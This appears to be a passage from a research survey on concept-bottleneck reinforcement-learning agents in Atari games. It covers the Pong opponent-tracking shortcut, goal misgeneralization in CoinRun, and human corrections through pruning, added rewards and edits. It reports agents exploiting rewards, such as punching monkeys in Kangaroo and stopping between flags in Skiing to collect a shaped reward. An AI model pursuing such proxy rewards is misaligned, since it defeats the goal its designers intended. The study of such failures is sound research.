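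They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156-pixel court, an agent could estimate it from the opponent's paddle with a typical error of about 4 pixels. That is a quarter of the height of the agent's own paddle, which is accurate enough to return most balls. The correlation may be somewhat weaker when a trained agent plays, because trained agents win points with shots that the opponent fails to follow.

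Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the opponent's paddle to the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This would explain the behaviour of pixel agents better than that of SCoBots, because SCoBots read positions from the console's memory.

They also concluded from the tree that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. The rule they print doesn't establish this, since most of its conditions test the distance to the ball. It shows that the opponent's position can change the decision, but they had to change the game to find out how much the agent's play depends on that position.

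Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained only on ordinary Pong in one altered version where the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. The pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots both fell to about the level of random play, which loses nearly every point, even though the ball was still visible. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their concept list did well, so the game was still playable.

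In another version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does this through the console's memory, where two cells hold the opponent's height. The game immediately overwrites any change to one cell, but changing the other moves the paddle. While the ball travels towards the agent, *HackAtari* keeps resetting the second cell to the height at which the opponent hit the ball.

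PPO agents trained from pixels on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 points on that game and −12.6 on the altered version, where the opponent is stationary. PPO agents trained on the altered version from the start scored 18.1 on it, so it is no harder to learn. Each score is an average over three training runs.

### Why importance maps gave no warning

Delfosse and colleagues had also made importance maps for their pixel agents. An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a network's choice of action. The maps for both the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and the two paddles, which a person would also watch. A viewer could easily conclude that the agents were following the ball and trying to hit it past the opponent.

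The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, since the agent did use it. But they show only where the influential pixels are, not what the network computes from them. The opponent's paddle would be highlighted in the same way whether the agent used it to aim a shot or to guess the height of the ball. The tree shows which quantity the agent uses, the vertical distance between the paddles, and the threshold above which the agent's paddle may move up.

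Delfosse and colleagues go further and question whether importance maps faithfully reflect a network's reasoning at all. The highlighted ball partly supports this doubt, because an agent that really followed the ball should still be able to play when the opponent disappears. However, the agent might have used the ball for something else, such as timing, in which case the map was accurate but too coarse to show how the agent used it.

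### A readable shortcut is still a shortcut

Three claims about the Pong case are easy to confuse: that the bottleneck made the shortcut readable, that it prevented the shortcut, and that only a bottleneck could have revealed it.

The evidence, mainly from one game, supports the claim about readability. A person noticed an odd quantity in a rule, found the reason for it in the game and confirmed the suspicion with a test. The researchers also used the tree to decide what to test in pixel agents, whose networks they could not read. End-to-end agents had played Pong since 2013 without anyone reporting this problem.

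In Kangaroo, the tree of an unguided agent showed that the agent punched monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. The reward encouraged this behavior, so it was not a shortcut in the same sense. In the *HackAtari* experiments, fighting monkeys earned about 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the intended goal.

Concept bottlenecks do not by themselves prevent agents from learning shortcuts. The unguided SCoBots learned the same shortcut as the pixel agents, and their performance dropped just as much when it was unavailable. Their concept list included the opponent's paddle, and the reward did not favor relying on the ball instead.

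*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that makes this clearer. The agents mentioned earlier that see only images of the detected objects use the paper's method, OCCAM. They have an ordinary image-processing network and receive no named quantities.

Six agents trained with PPO on ordinary Pong, each with a different input. Four saw processed images of the game. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks turn every object into a plain white box, class masks give each type of object its own colour, and planes put each type in a separate layer. For comparison, a fifth agent saw ordinary greyscale frames and a sixth received a list of named object properties.

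| Input | Ordinary Pong | Stationary opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale frames | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of named properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the named list had the largest drop, from winning ordinary Pong 21–0 to losing almost every point in both altered versions. The agents with masks still won every point against a hidden opponent and usually beat a stationary one. The named list included every relevant value, but the agent that had it still didn't use the right one.

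Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks process their input. The ball's height and the opponent's height are equally easy to read from a list of numbers. With a picture, the image-processing network combines neighbouring pixels first, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when they meet, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. This can be only part of the explanation, since the agent with greyscale frames used the same kind of network and still lost to the stationary opponent, so removing the background must have helped too.

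They present the result as evidence against the view that fixing the Pong problem requires named concepts. The result does show that an agent can largely avoid this shortcut without them. But a person can't read an OCCAM agent's decision rule, so only the altered games revealed that it had avoided the shortcut.

Masks can also introduce new problems. In Riverraid, where the player flies a jet along a river, the masks hide the river. On the ordinary course, the agents with masks scored about 8,000 points, as many as the agent with full frames. When the researchers replaced the course with a straight river, the agents with masks scored between 2,700 and 2,950, and the agent with full frames scored 6,689. The agents with masks couldn't see the banks and had probably memorised their positions. A concept list that left out the river could lead an agent to do the same.

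### CoinRun and shortcuts found without a bottleneck

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents from pixels on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The layout differed from level to level, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a route. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

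Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a successful replication. *CoinRun* (2023) found that the coin mattered little. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the relocated coin in 59.1% of test levels, mostly by running into it on the way, compared with the paper's baseline of 55.5% for an agent that ignores the coin.

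The researchers found this without reading the agent's policy. They knew that the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so they separated the two and watched what the agent did. They found similar faults in other games. In one maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The claim that only a bottleneck could reveal such a shortcut is therefore wrong as a general rule, and doubtful even for Pong. The 99.6% correlation came from object positions recorded during random play, so anyone could have computed it without training a concept-based agent. The tree was useful because it gave someone a reason to look, but a routine check of every pair of moving objects would also have picked out the ball and the opponent.

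Changing CoinRun's training levels also reduced the fault, without using named concepts. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. Such changes require someone to know, or guess, which two features to separate.

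### Seventeen modified games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether agents depend on details that people can do without. The same twelve kinds of agent whose scores on 17 unmodified Atari games appeared earlier were run, without further training, on modified versions of those games. Some modifications change only colours, and others change how the game behaves. The main text gives 30 modifications, while the appendix lists 32.

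The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one modification. They report 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised an original game, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played the modified version for another 15.

To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, R, from the player's score, M, in both versions:

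change = [(M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

A value of −100% means the player does no better than random play in the modified game. In Frostbite, for example, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, and the modification lines the blocks up and stops them. People's scores rose by about 480% on this scale, while SCoBots' scores fell by about 97%.

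The next table gives raw scores for some of the modifications, with the original score before the arrow. Object-list PPO acts on named object properties, as SCoBots do, but does not use relations.

| Game and modification | People | PPO from pixels | IMPALA | Object-list PPO | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
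| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| MsPacman: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

Every kind of agent did worse overall on the modified games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, 20%, and dropped by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. But like the other object-based agents, they had large drops on most gameplay changes.

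Colour changes had little effect on SCoBots, partly because recolouring a boxer doesn't change the position they read from the console's memory. A SCoBot that had to find objects on the screen might be less robust, since its detector could fail to recognise a red boxer.

The 20% figure is also hard to interpret because these SCoBots started from low scores. For instance, they scored 0 in the original Kangaroo, so their score could not fall. It is unclear whether they were guided agents, but if they were, human pruning of their concepts may partly explain the small drop. Object-list PPO had no such pruning, and its score in Freeway fell from 31 to 0 when the cars stopped, while the SCoBots' score rose to 41. Named values alone evidently don't ensure that an agent can handle an easier version of its game.

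IMPALA, which learns from pixels, still averaged more than the human reference on the modified games. But it lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games that people played, so the high average partly reflects its high scores in some of the original games. In the original StarGunner, for example, it scored about 167,000 points, compared with a human reference of 10,250.

IMPALA was also the only pixel agent of the six that largely avoided the Pong shortcut. Against the stationary opponent, its score fell only from 9 to 6, while the other five scored between −13 and −18. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's robustness comes from how it collects experience and updates its policy. According to the appendix, their PPO agent used a similar network and still fell from 18 to −15, so the network is probably not the main reason. The OCCAM agents with object masks and binary masks each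 scored 12 against the stationary opponent, so they kept most of their advantage over the pixel-based PPO agent.

### Unfamiliar input or the wrong goal?

An agent may score poorly in a modified game because it learned a shortcut, or because the input is unlike anything it met in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the agent still behaves competently. An agent that no longer does anything sensible has suffered a *capability failure*, whereas *goal misgeneralisation* means that it skilfully pursues some other goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they dodged obstacles on their way past the coin.

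They make the distinction precise by comparing how probable the agent's behaviour τ, its sequence of states and actions, is under two explanations. The probability is p_agt(τ) if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it is following a rule that isn't directed at any goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent gets a low reward in the new situation and that, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

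By this standard, the test with a hidden opponent is ambiguous, because an agent that plays like a random one isn't visibly pursuing anything. A Pong screen with only one paddle is a new kind of image for a pixel agent, and concept-based agents have the same difficulty. If the program fills in missing objects as Grandien and colleagues describe, the distance between the paddles becomes zero at every step. The rule that requires this distance to be more than 8 pixels can then never move the paddle up, however far above it the ball is. In ordinary play, a distance of zero means the paddles are level, which usually means the agent's paddle is already level with the ball. Hiding the opponent therefore falsely indicates at every step that the agent's paddle is in the right place.

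The collapse still shows that the agent depends on the opponent's position. But it can't show whether the agent learned to follow the opponent or learned a sensible combination of cues that fails when one is missing.

Blüml and colleagues reply to the objection that their modifications make the games easier. Earlier studies had tested agents on more complex versions, where a drop in score could just mean the task had become too hard. In the new study, people's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist and more clearly in MsPacman, where the researchers suspect fatigue or habits that suited only the original maze. The researchers argue that if people can cope with a change after a few minutes of practice, an agent that has really learned the game should too.

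This reply addresses the modified game's difficulty better than its unfamiliarity. People had seen many red objects before they played Boxing, but the agents had never seen a red boxer. It is also reasonable to learn to recognise a boxer by its colour when the colour never changes. The human comparison is also imperfect because everyone played the modified version last, after up to half an hour on the original, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' policies stayed fixed.

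Some modifications also remove the agent's usual source of points. In Kangaroo, the easier version removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, and nearly every agent scored about zero. An agent that earned most of its points by punching monkeys will score little without them. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO scored zero in this version even after training on it, so a zero there is weak evidence of a shortcut.

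The stationary opponent in Pong is a better test. Both paddles and the ball are visible and in ordinary places, and the only change is that the opponent no longer follows the ball. IMPALA and the OCCAM agents coped fairly well, so the change does not disable every agent. The combination of positions is still unfamiliar, but any test of this shortcut has that problem. When two cues nearly always agree in training, a test has to make them disagree to show which one an agent follows.

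The agent's movements could provide stronger evidence than its score. An agent that copies the opponent should move its paddle to the stationary opponent's height and stay there while the ball goes past. An agent that is merely confused by the new situation would have no reason to stop there. Recording the paddle's position would distinguish the two equally well for pixel agents and agents with a concept bottleneck.

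## Can people correct a policy through its concepts?

People can correct a concept-based policy by removing concepts, by adding a reward computed from concepts, or by overwriting concept values while the agent runs. Delfosse and colleagues repaired faults in policies for Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing by removing concepts and adding rewards. However, the researchers acted as the experts themselves, and the added rewards might have helped a pixel-based agent just as much.

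| Correction | What the person does | Needs retraining? | Fault it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept pruning | Removes concepts from the list | Yes | The policy relies on the wrong quantity |
| Concept-based reward | Adds a reward computed from concepts | Yes | The game's own reward is misleading or comes too late |
| Intervention | Overwrites a concept value during play | No | The concept predictor has misread the input |

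### Removing the opponent from Pong

A user of SCoBots can remove an object, one of its properties, a relation function or a joystick command, or stop a function from applying to a particular pair of objects. To counter the Pong shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of concepts and trained new agents. Removing only the vertical distance between the two paddles would be a weak fix if the list still contained each paddle's vertical position, because a neural selector could subtract one from the other.

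The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, about the same as the unguided agents' 17.2. They could also play the version with a hidden opponent, where the unguided agents had failed. Hiding the opponent can't affect their play, because a SCoBot without the opponent in its list receives the same values whether or not the opponent is visible. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agent can win by returning the ball at steep angles, which makes it hard for the opponent to reach.

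Pruning removes the good uses of a concept along with the bad ones. A Pong agent that can't see its opponent can't aim away from it, though this seems to matter little in practice. In Boxing, pruning removed all direct information about motion, which may explain the guided agents' lower score.

If the decision rule is readable, a person can also edit it. Kohler and colleagues did this with one of INTERPRETER's short Pong programs, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in the one comparison that used it. Without any retraining, the edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer did badly against an opponent that stops moving. The edit was easy because the two heights are on the same scale and nearly always agree, so the old threshold still made sense. Most faults won't have a substitute that matches so closely.

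### Adding a reward written in concepts

Delfosse and colleagues define the expert's extra reward as a weighted sum of relational concepts:

R_exp = Σ α_g · g,

where g is the current value of a concept and α_g is a weight that the expert chooses. A positive weight rewards the agent for a high value, and a negative weight penalises it. Training adds this sum to the game's own reward at every step.

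In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, which was higher when the two were level. This helps early in training, when points are rare. Only the outer 3 pixels at each end of the 16-pixel paddle produce a steep shot, and they estimate that an untrained agent has about a 3% chance of winning the point with each attempt. In their experiment, a random agent took an average of 2,230 steps to score. With the extra reward, an agent at the start of training scored about once every 820 steps.

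They also observed that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent. A reward may therefore correct the shortcut even if the opponent stays in the concept list, but they did not report these agents' scores in the altered games.

The weights need careful tuning because the extra reward arrives at every step. With a penalty of 0.01 per pixel of distance, an agent that stayed 10 pixels from the ball's height would lose 0.1 per step, or 6 over the 60 steps a point typically lasts. The point itself is worth only 1, so the agent could gain more by following the ball closely than by winning.

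### Getting the kangaroo to climb

In Kangaroo, the game's own reward causes the problem, because punching monkeys pays better than climbing to the joey.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. They describe it in the main text as based on the distance to the joey, but the program in their appendix first works out which floor the kangaroo is on. It then gives 1 point for every pixel moved in the right direction for that floor and 0.2 points for every pixel climbed. A reward based simply on distance would sometimes mislead the agent. On the second floor, for instance, the agent must go left to reach the next ladder, while the joey is to the right. Along the route described earlier, with 302 pixels of walking and 129 of climbing, the agent would collect about 328 extra points.

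The formula for R_exp can't express this reward with fixed weights, because horizontal movement counts as positive on one floor and negative on the next. The program also contains the route, which is the main thing the agent would otherwise have to discover.

With this reward, the guided agents scored 100% on a test of level completion, while the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete the level. The added reward probably caused this, since it encourages exactly this behaviour. But Delfosse and colleagues also shortened the guided agents' lists of concepts and joystick commands, and did not test each change separately.

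### Why return is a misleading measure here

The cost of a bottleneck, as defined earlier, treats every point as equally desirable. Suppose we split each agent's return into G, the points it earns while pursuing the intended goal, and X, the points it earns by exploiting a badly chosen reward. Then

cost = (G_end-to-end − G_concepts) + (X_end-to-end − X_concepts).

Only the difference in G matters to someone who wants the joey rescued. If an agent stops exploiting the reward, X falls and the measured performance cost rises, even though the agent now does what people wanted.

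In Kangaroo, guided SCoBots scored 4,050 points, which is 3,260 more than PPO-v5 but 9,247 fewer than PPO-v4. Delfosse and colleagues don't report how much of PPO-v4's score came from punching monkeys. In the *HackAtari* experiments, the ratio of points from fighting to points from climbing was 4.5 to 1. If that ratio applied to PPO-v4, an agent that switched from fighting to climbing would drop from 13,297 points to about 2,950 without becoming less skilful, and the guided SCoBots' lower score would involve no real loss. This is only an illustration, because the ratio comes from other agents and settings.

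BlendRL's rules lead the kangaroo to the ladders, but most of its return in Kangaroo probably came from fighting enemies. It scored 12,619 with enemies in the game and averaged only 187 when Shindo and colleagues removed them. PPO scored 0 without enemies, so the rules did help.

Seaquest has a similar mismatch between reward and goal. The manual says to rescue divers, but agents earn their points mostly by shooting enemies. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the start of an INTERPRETER program that makes the submarine go up if it has a diver on board. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This correction may still not match the intended goal very well, because a submarine that surfaces with fewer than six divers loses one of them, which makes going up after every pick-up a poor way to complete a full rescue.

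However, not every low score is due to a bad reward. In Boxing, nobody has argued that the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, so the guided agents' lower return is a real loss. To tell the two cases apart, it is better to measure how often an agent achieves the intended goal, as in the Kangaroo test, than to assume that a low score reflects good behaviour.

### Two attempts to teach skiing

In Skiing, the game's reward describes the goal reasonably well but is hard to learn from. The agent receives a small time penalty at each step, but the score doesn't reflect how many gates (pairs of flags) it went through until the end. By then, it is difficult for the agent to work out which of its earlier turns mattered.

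Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being horizontally close to both flags of the next gate:

R_1 = −(|x_player − x_flag1| + |x_player − x_flag2|).

The minus sign follows the paper's description, since the printed formula would reward the skier for being far away. The two distances add up to the width of the gate when the skier is anywhere between the flags, and to more when the skier is outside them. The skier therefore earns the highest possible reward at every step spent between the flags, regardless of the exact position.

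The agent learned to stop between the flags. Going on would have meant lining up with a new gate and earning less until it got there. The researchers then added a reward for downhill speed, which made standing still less attractive.

The paper's main text gives a different version of the distance reward, based on how much closer the skier has come since the previous step. Unlike the first attempt, this version doesn't reward waiting. If the skier moves from 40 pixels away to 10, the changes add up to 30 however many steps it takes. The appendix, however, describes the repair as the original distance reward plus speed, so it is unclear which version the final agents used.

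The guided agents averaged −6,530 points, while the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents both averaged −23,004. The higher return is good evidence of better play in this game because the score depends on time and gates. Delfosse and colleagues describe the result as reaching human scores, though the human reference is somewhat higher, at −4,336.

Although the first Skiing reward was a short formula with named quantities, the people who wrote it didn't foresee what the agent would do. Being able to read a reward doesn't make it easy to predict the behaviour that will maximise it.

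### Would the same rewards help a pixel agent?

An agent that sees only pixels can still learn from these rewards, because a separate program can read the object positions needed to calculate them from the console's memory during training. HackAtari, software by Delfosse and colleagues, can change a game's rewards in this way for any agent design, for example to discourage shooting.

In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested pixel agents with rewards based on objects. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, a description of each game and its objects. The model first wrote functions for useful relations, such as whether two objects collide, and then combined them into a reward. In a simpler version, it skipped the first step and wrote the reward directly. PPO agents then trained for 10 million frames on the written reward instead of the game's score. The table shows their average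 game scores over three training runs.

| Game | Game's own reward | Written reward, relations first | Written reward, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 |

The pixel agents learned Freeway and Pong almost as well from the written rewards as from the real ones. The simpler Freeway reward failed because the program didn't recognise the chicken that the agent controls. A person could find this bug by reading the code.

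The Skiing reward appears to repeat the mistake of Delfosse and colleagues. It gives 0.5 for passing through a gate, but the check tests only whether the skier is horizontally between two flags, not whether the skier has reached them. An agent could apparently collect the reward repeatedly by lining up with a gate and stopping.

*OCALM* shows that a pixel agent can learn from a concept-based reward, but it doesn't compare pixel agents with SCoBots. Delfosse and colleagues gave their extra rewards only to the guided SCoBots, so their experiments can't show whether acting through concepts made the Kangaroo and Skiing repairs possible. A direct test would give a pixel PPO agent the same progress rewards and measure how often it reaches the joey or passes a gate.

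Pruning depends more on the bottleneck, because a pixel network has no "opponent" input to remove. Someone could instead erase the opponent from the frames or, as in the *HackAtari* experiments, train the agent on a game in which the opponent's position is no longer a reliable cue.

### Overwriting concepts during play

Overwriting a concept changes only the values the policy receives, not the policy itself. In the tag game with real robots, Zabounidis and colleagues raised the bottleneck policy's wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 by replacing wrong concepts with true ones. Ye and colleagues altered their agent's behavior by changing a single concept, whether a door was open. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues found that correcting half of the concepts raised their policy's score by only 7%.

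Overwriting concept values can fail when a policy has a bypass, because people can't correct the unnamed values it carries. It can also fail when a concept is missing from the list, since a person can't supply a value for it. Corrections can also help less than expected if the action selector has adapted to the predictor's usual errors, because the true values then differ from the inputs it learned to use.

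Correcting concept values also can't repair a policy that uses accurate values in the wrong way. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent already had the ball's correct position, so entering it again would change nothing. Entering the ball's height as the opponent's height might well improve the agent's play, but the value would no longer match its name.

People also can't check a list of concepts as fast as some agents act. An Atari game runs at about 60 frames per second, so an agent that acts every five frames makes about 12 decisions per second. In the experiments on tag and CartPole, a program that already knew the true values made the corrections. A person could realistically overwrite concepts only in a slower task, or when a value, such as the state of a door, stays wrong for a long time.

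### When other people make the changes

Delfosse and colleagues describe their expert feedback as simulated and report that they did no research with human subjects. They also knew what was wrong before they chose each repair. The decision tree helped them find the Pong shortcut, but they had to know how Pong works to see that relying on the opponent was a fault. In Kangaroo, they knew both the intended goal and the route. Their results show that a well-informed expert can correct these agents, but not whether an ordinary user could find the fault and choose a suitable repair.

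A study with independent users found mixed results for a related kind of correction. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an AI teammate cook and deliver soup. Most of the AI teammates chose their actions using a decision tree with named inputs, such as what each player is holding and whether a pot is full. Participants were split into five groups of ten, and each person played four games in each of two kitchens.

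| Teammate | What happened between games |
|---|---|
| Tree that the participant could edit | The participant changed its conditions, its actions or their probabilities |
| Tree that kept learning | The AI trained for five minutes on recent play, then the participant saw the new tree |
| Fixed, visible tree | The participant looked at the tree |
| Fixed, hidden tree | The participant took a break |
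| Fixed neural network | The participant took a break |

In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. There, the group with the neural network scored significantly higher than all four groups with trees, and no group improved significantly over its four games. But a few people who edited their tree beat the best score in the neural network group.

In the other kitchen, the players could work separately or together. People who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people with a fixed tree, and their scores improved from game to game. The neural network still did better than the edited trees, but not significantly. Seeing the tree without being able to change it did not measurably help.

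The trees started out worse than the neural networks, scoring 22% less in simulation in the first kitchen and 42% less in the second. This gap doesn't measure the loss from readability alone, because the networks had learned with a more varied set of partners. The trees were also very small, with only two or three possible outcomes each, so participants had plenty of room to improve them.

Some people also made better edits than others. In the second kitchen, participants who already knew about decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing tool averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and Paleja and colleagues note that some people found it good and others poor.

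These participants were trying to raise their team's score, and the researchers had not asked them to look for a hidden fault. They edited decision rules and did not prune concepts or write rewards. A closer test of the claims about SCoBots would be to give the Pong tree to people who don't know about the shortcut and count how many find and fix it. A second group could receive only recordings of the agent playing ordinary and altered games, and comparing the two groups would show how much the readable concepts help.
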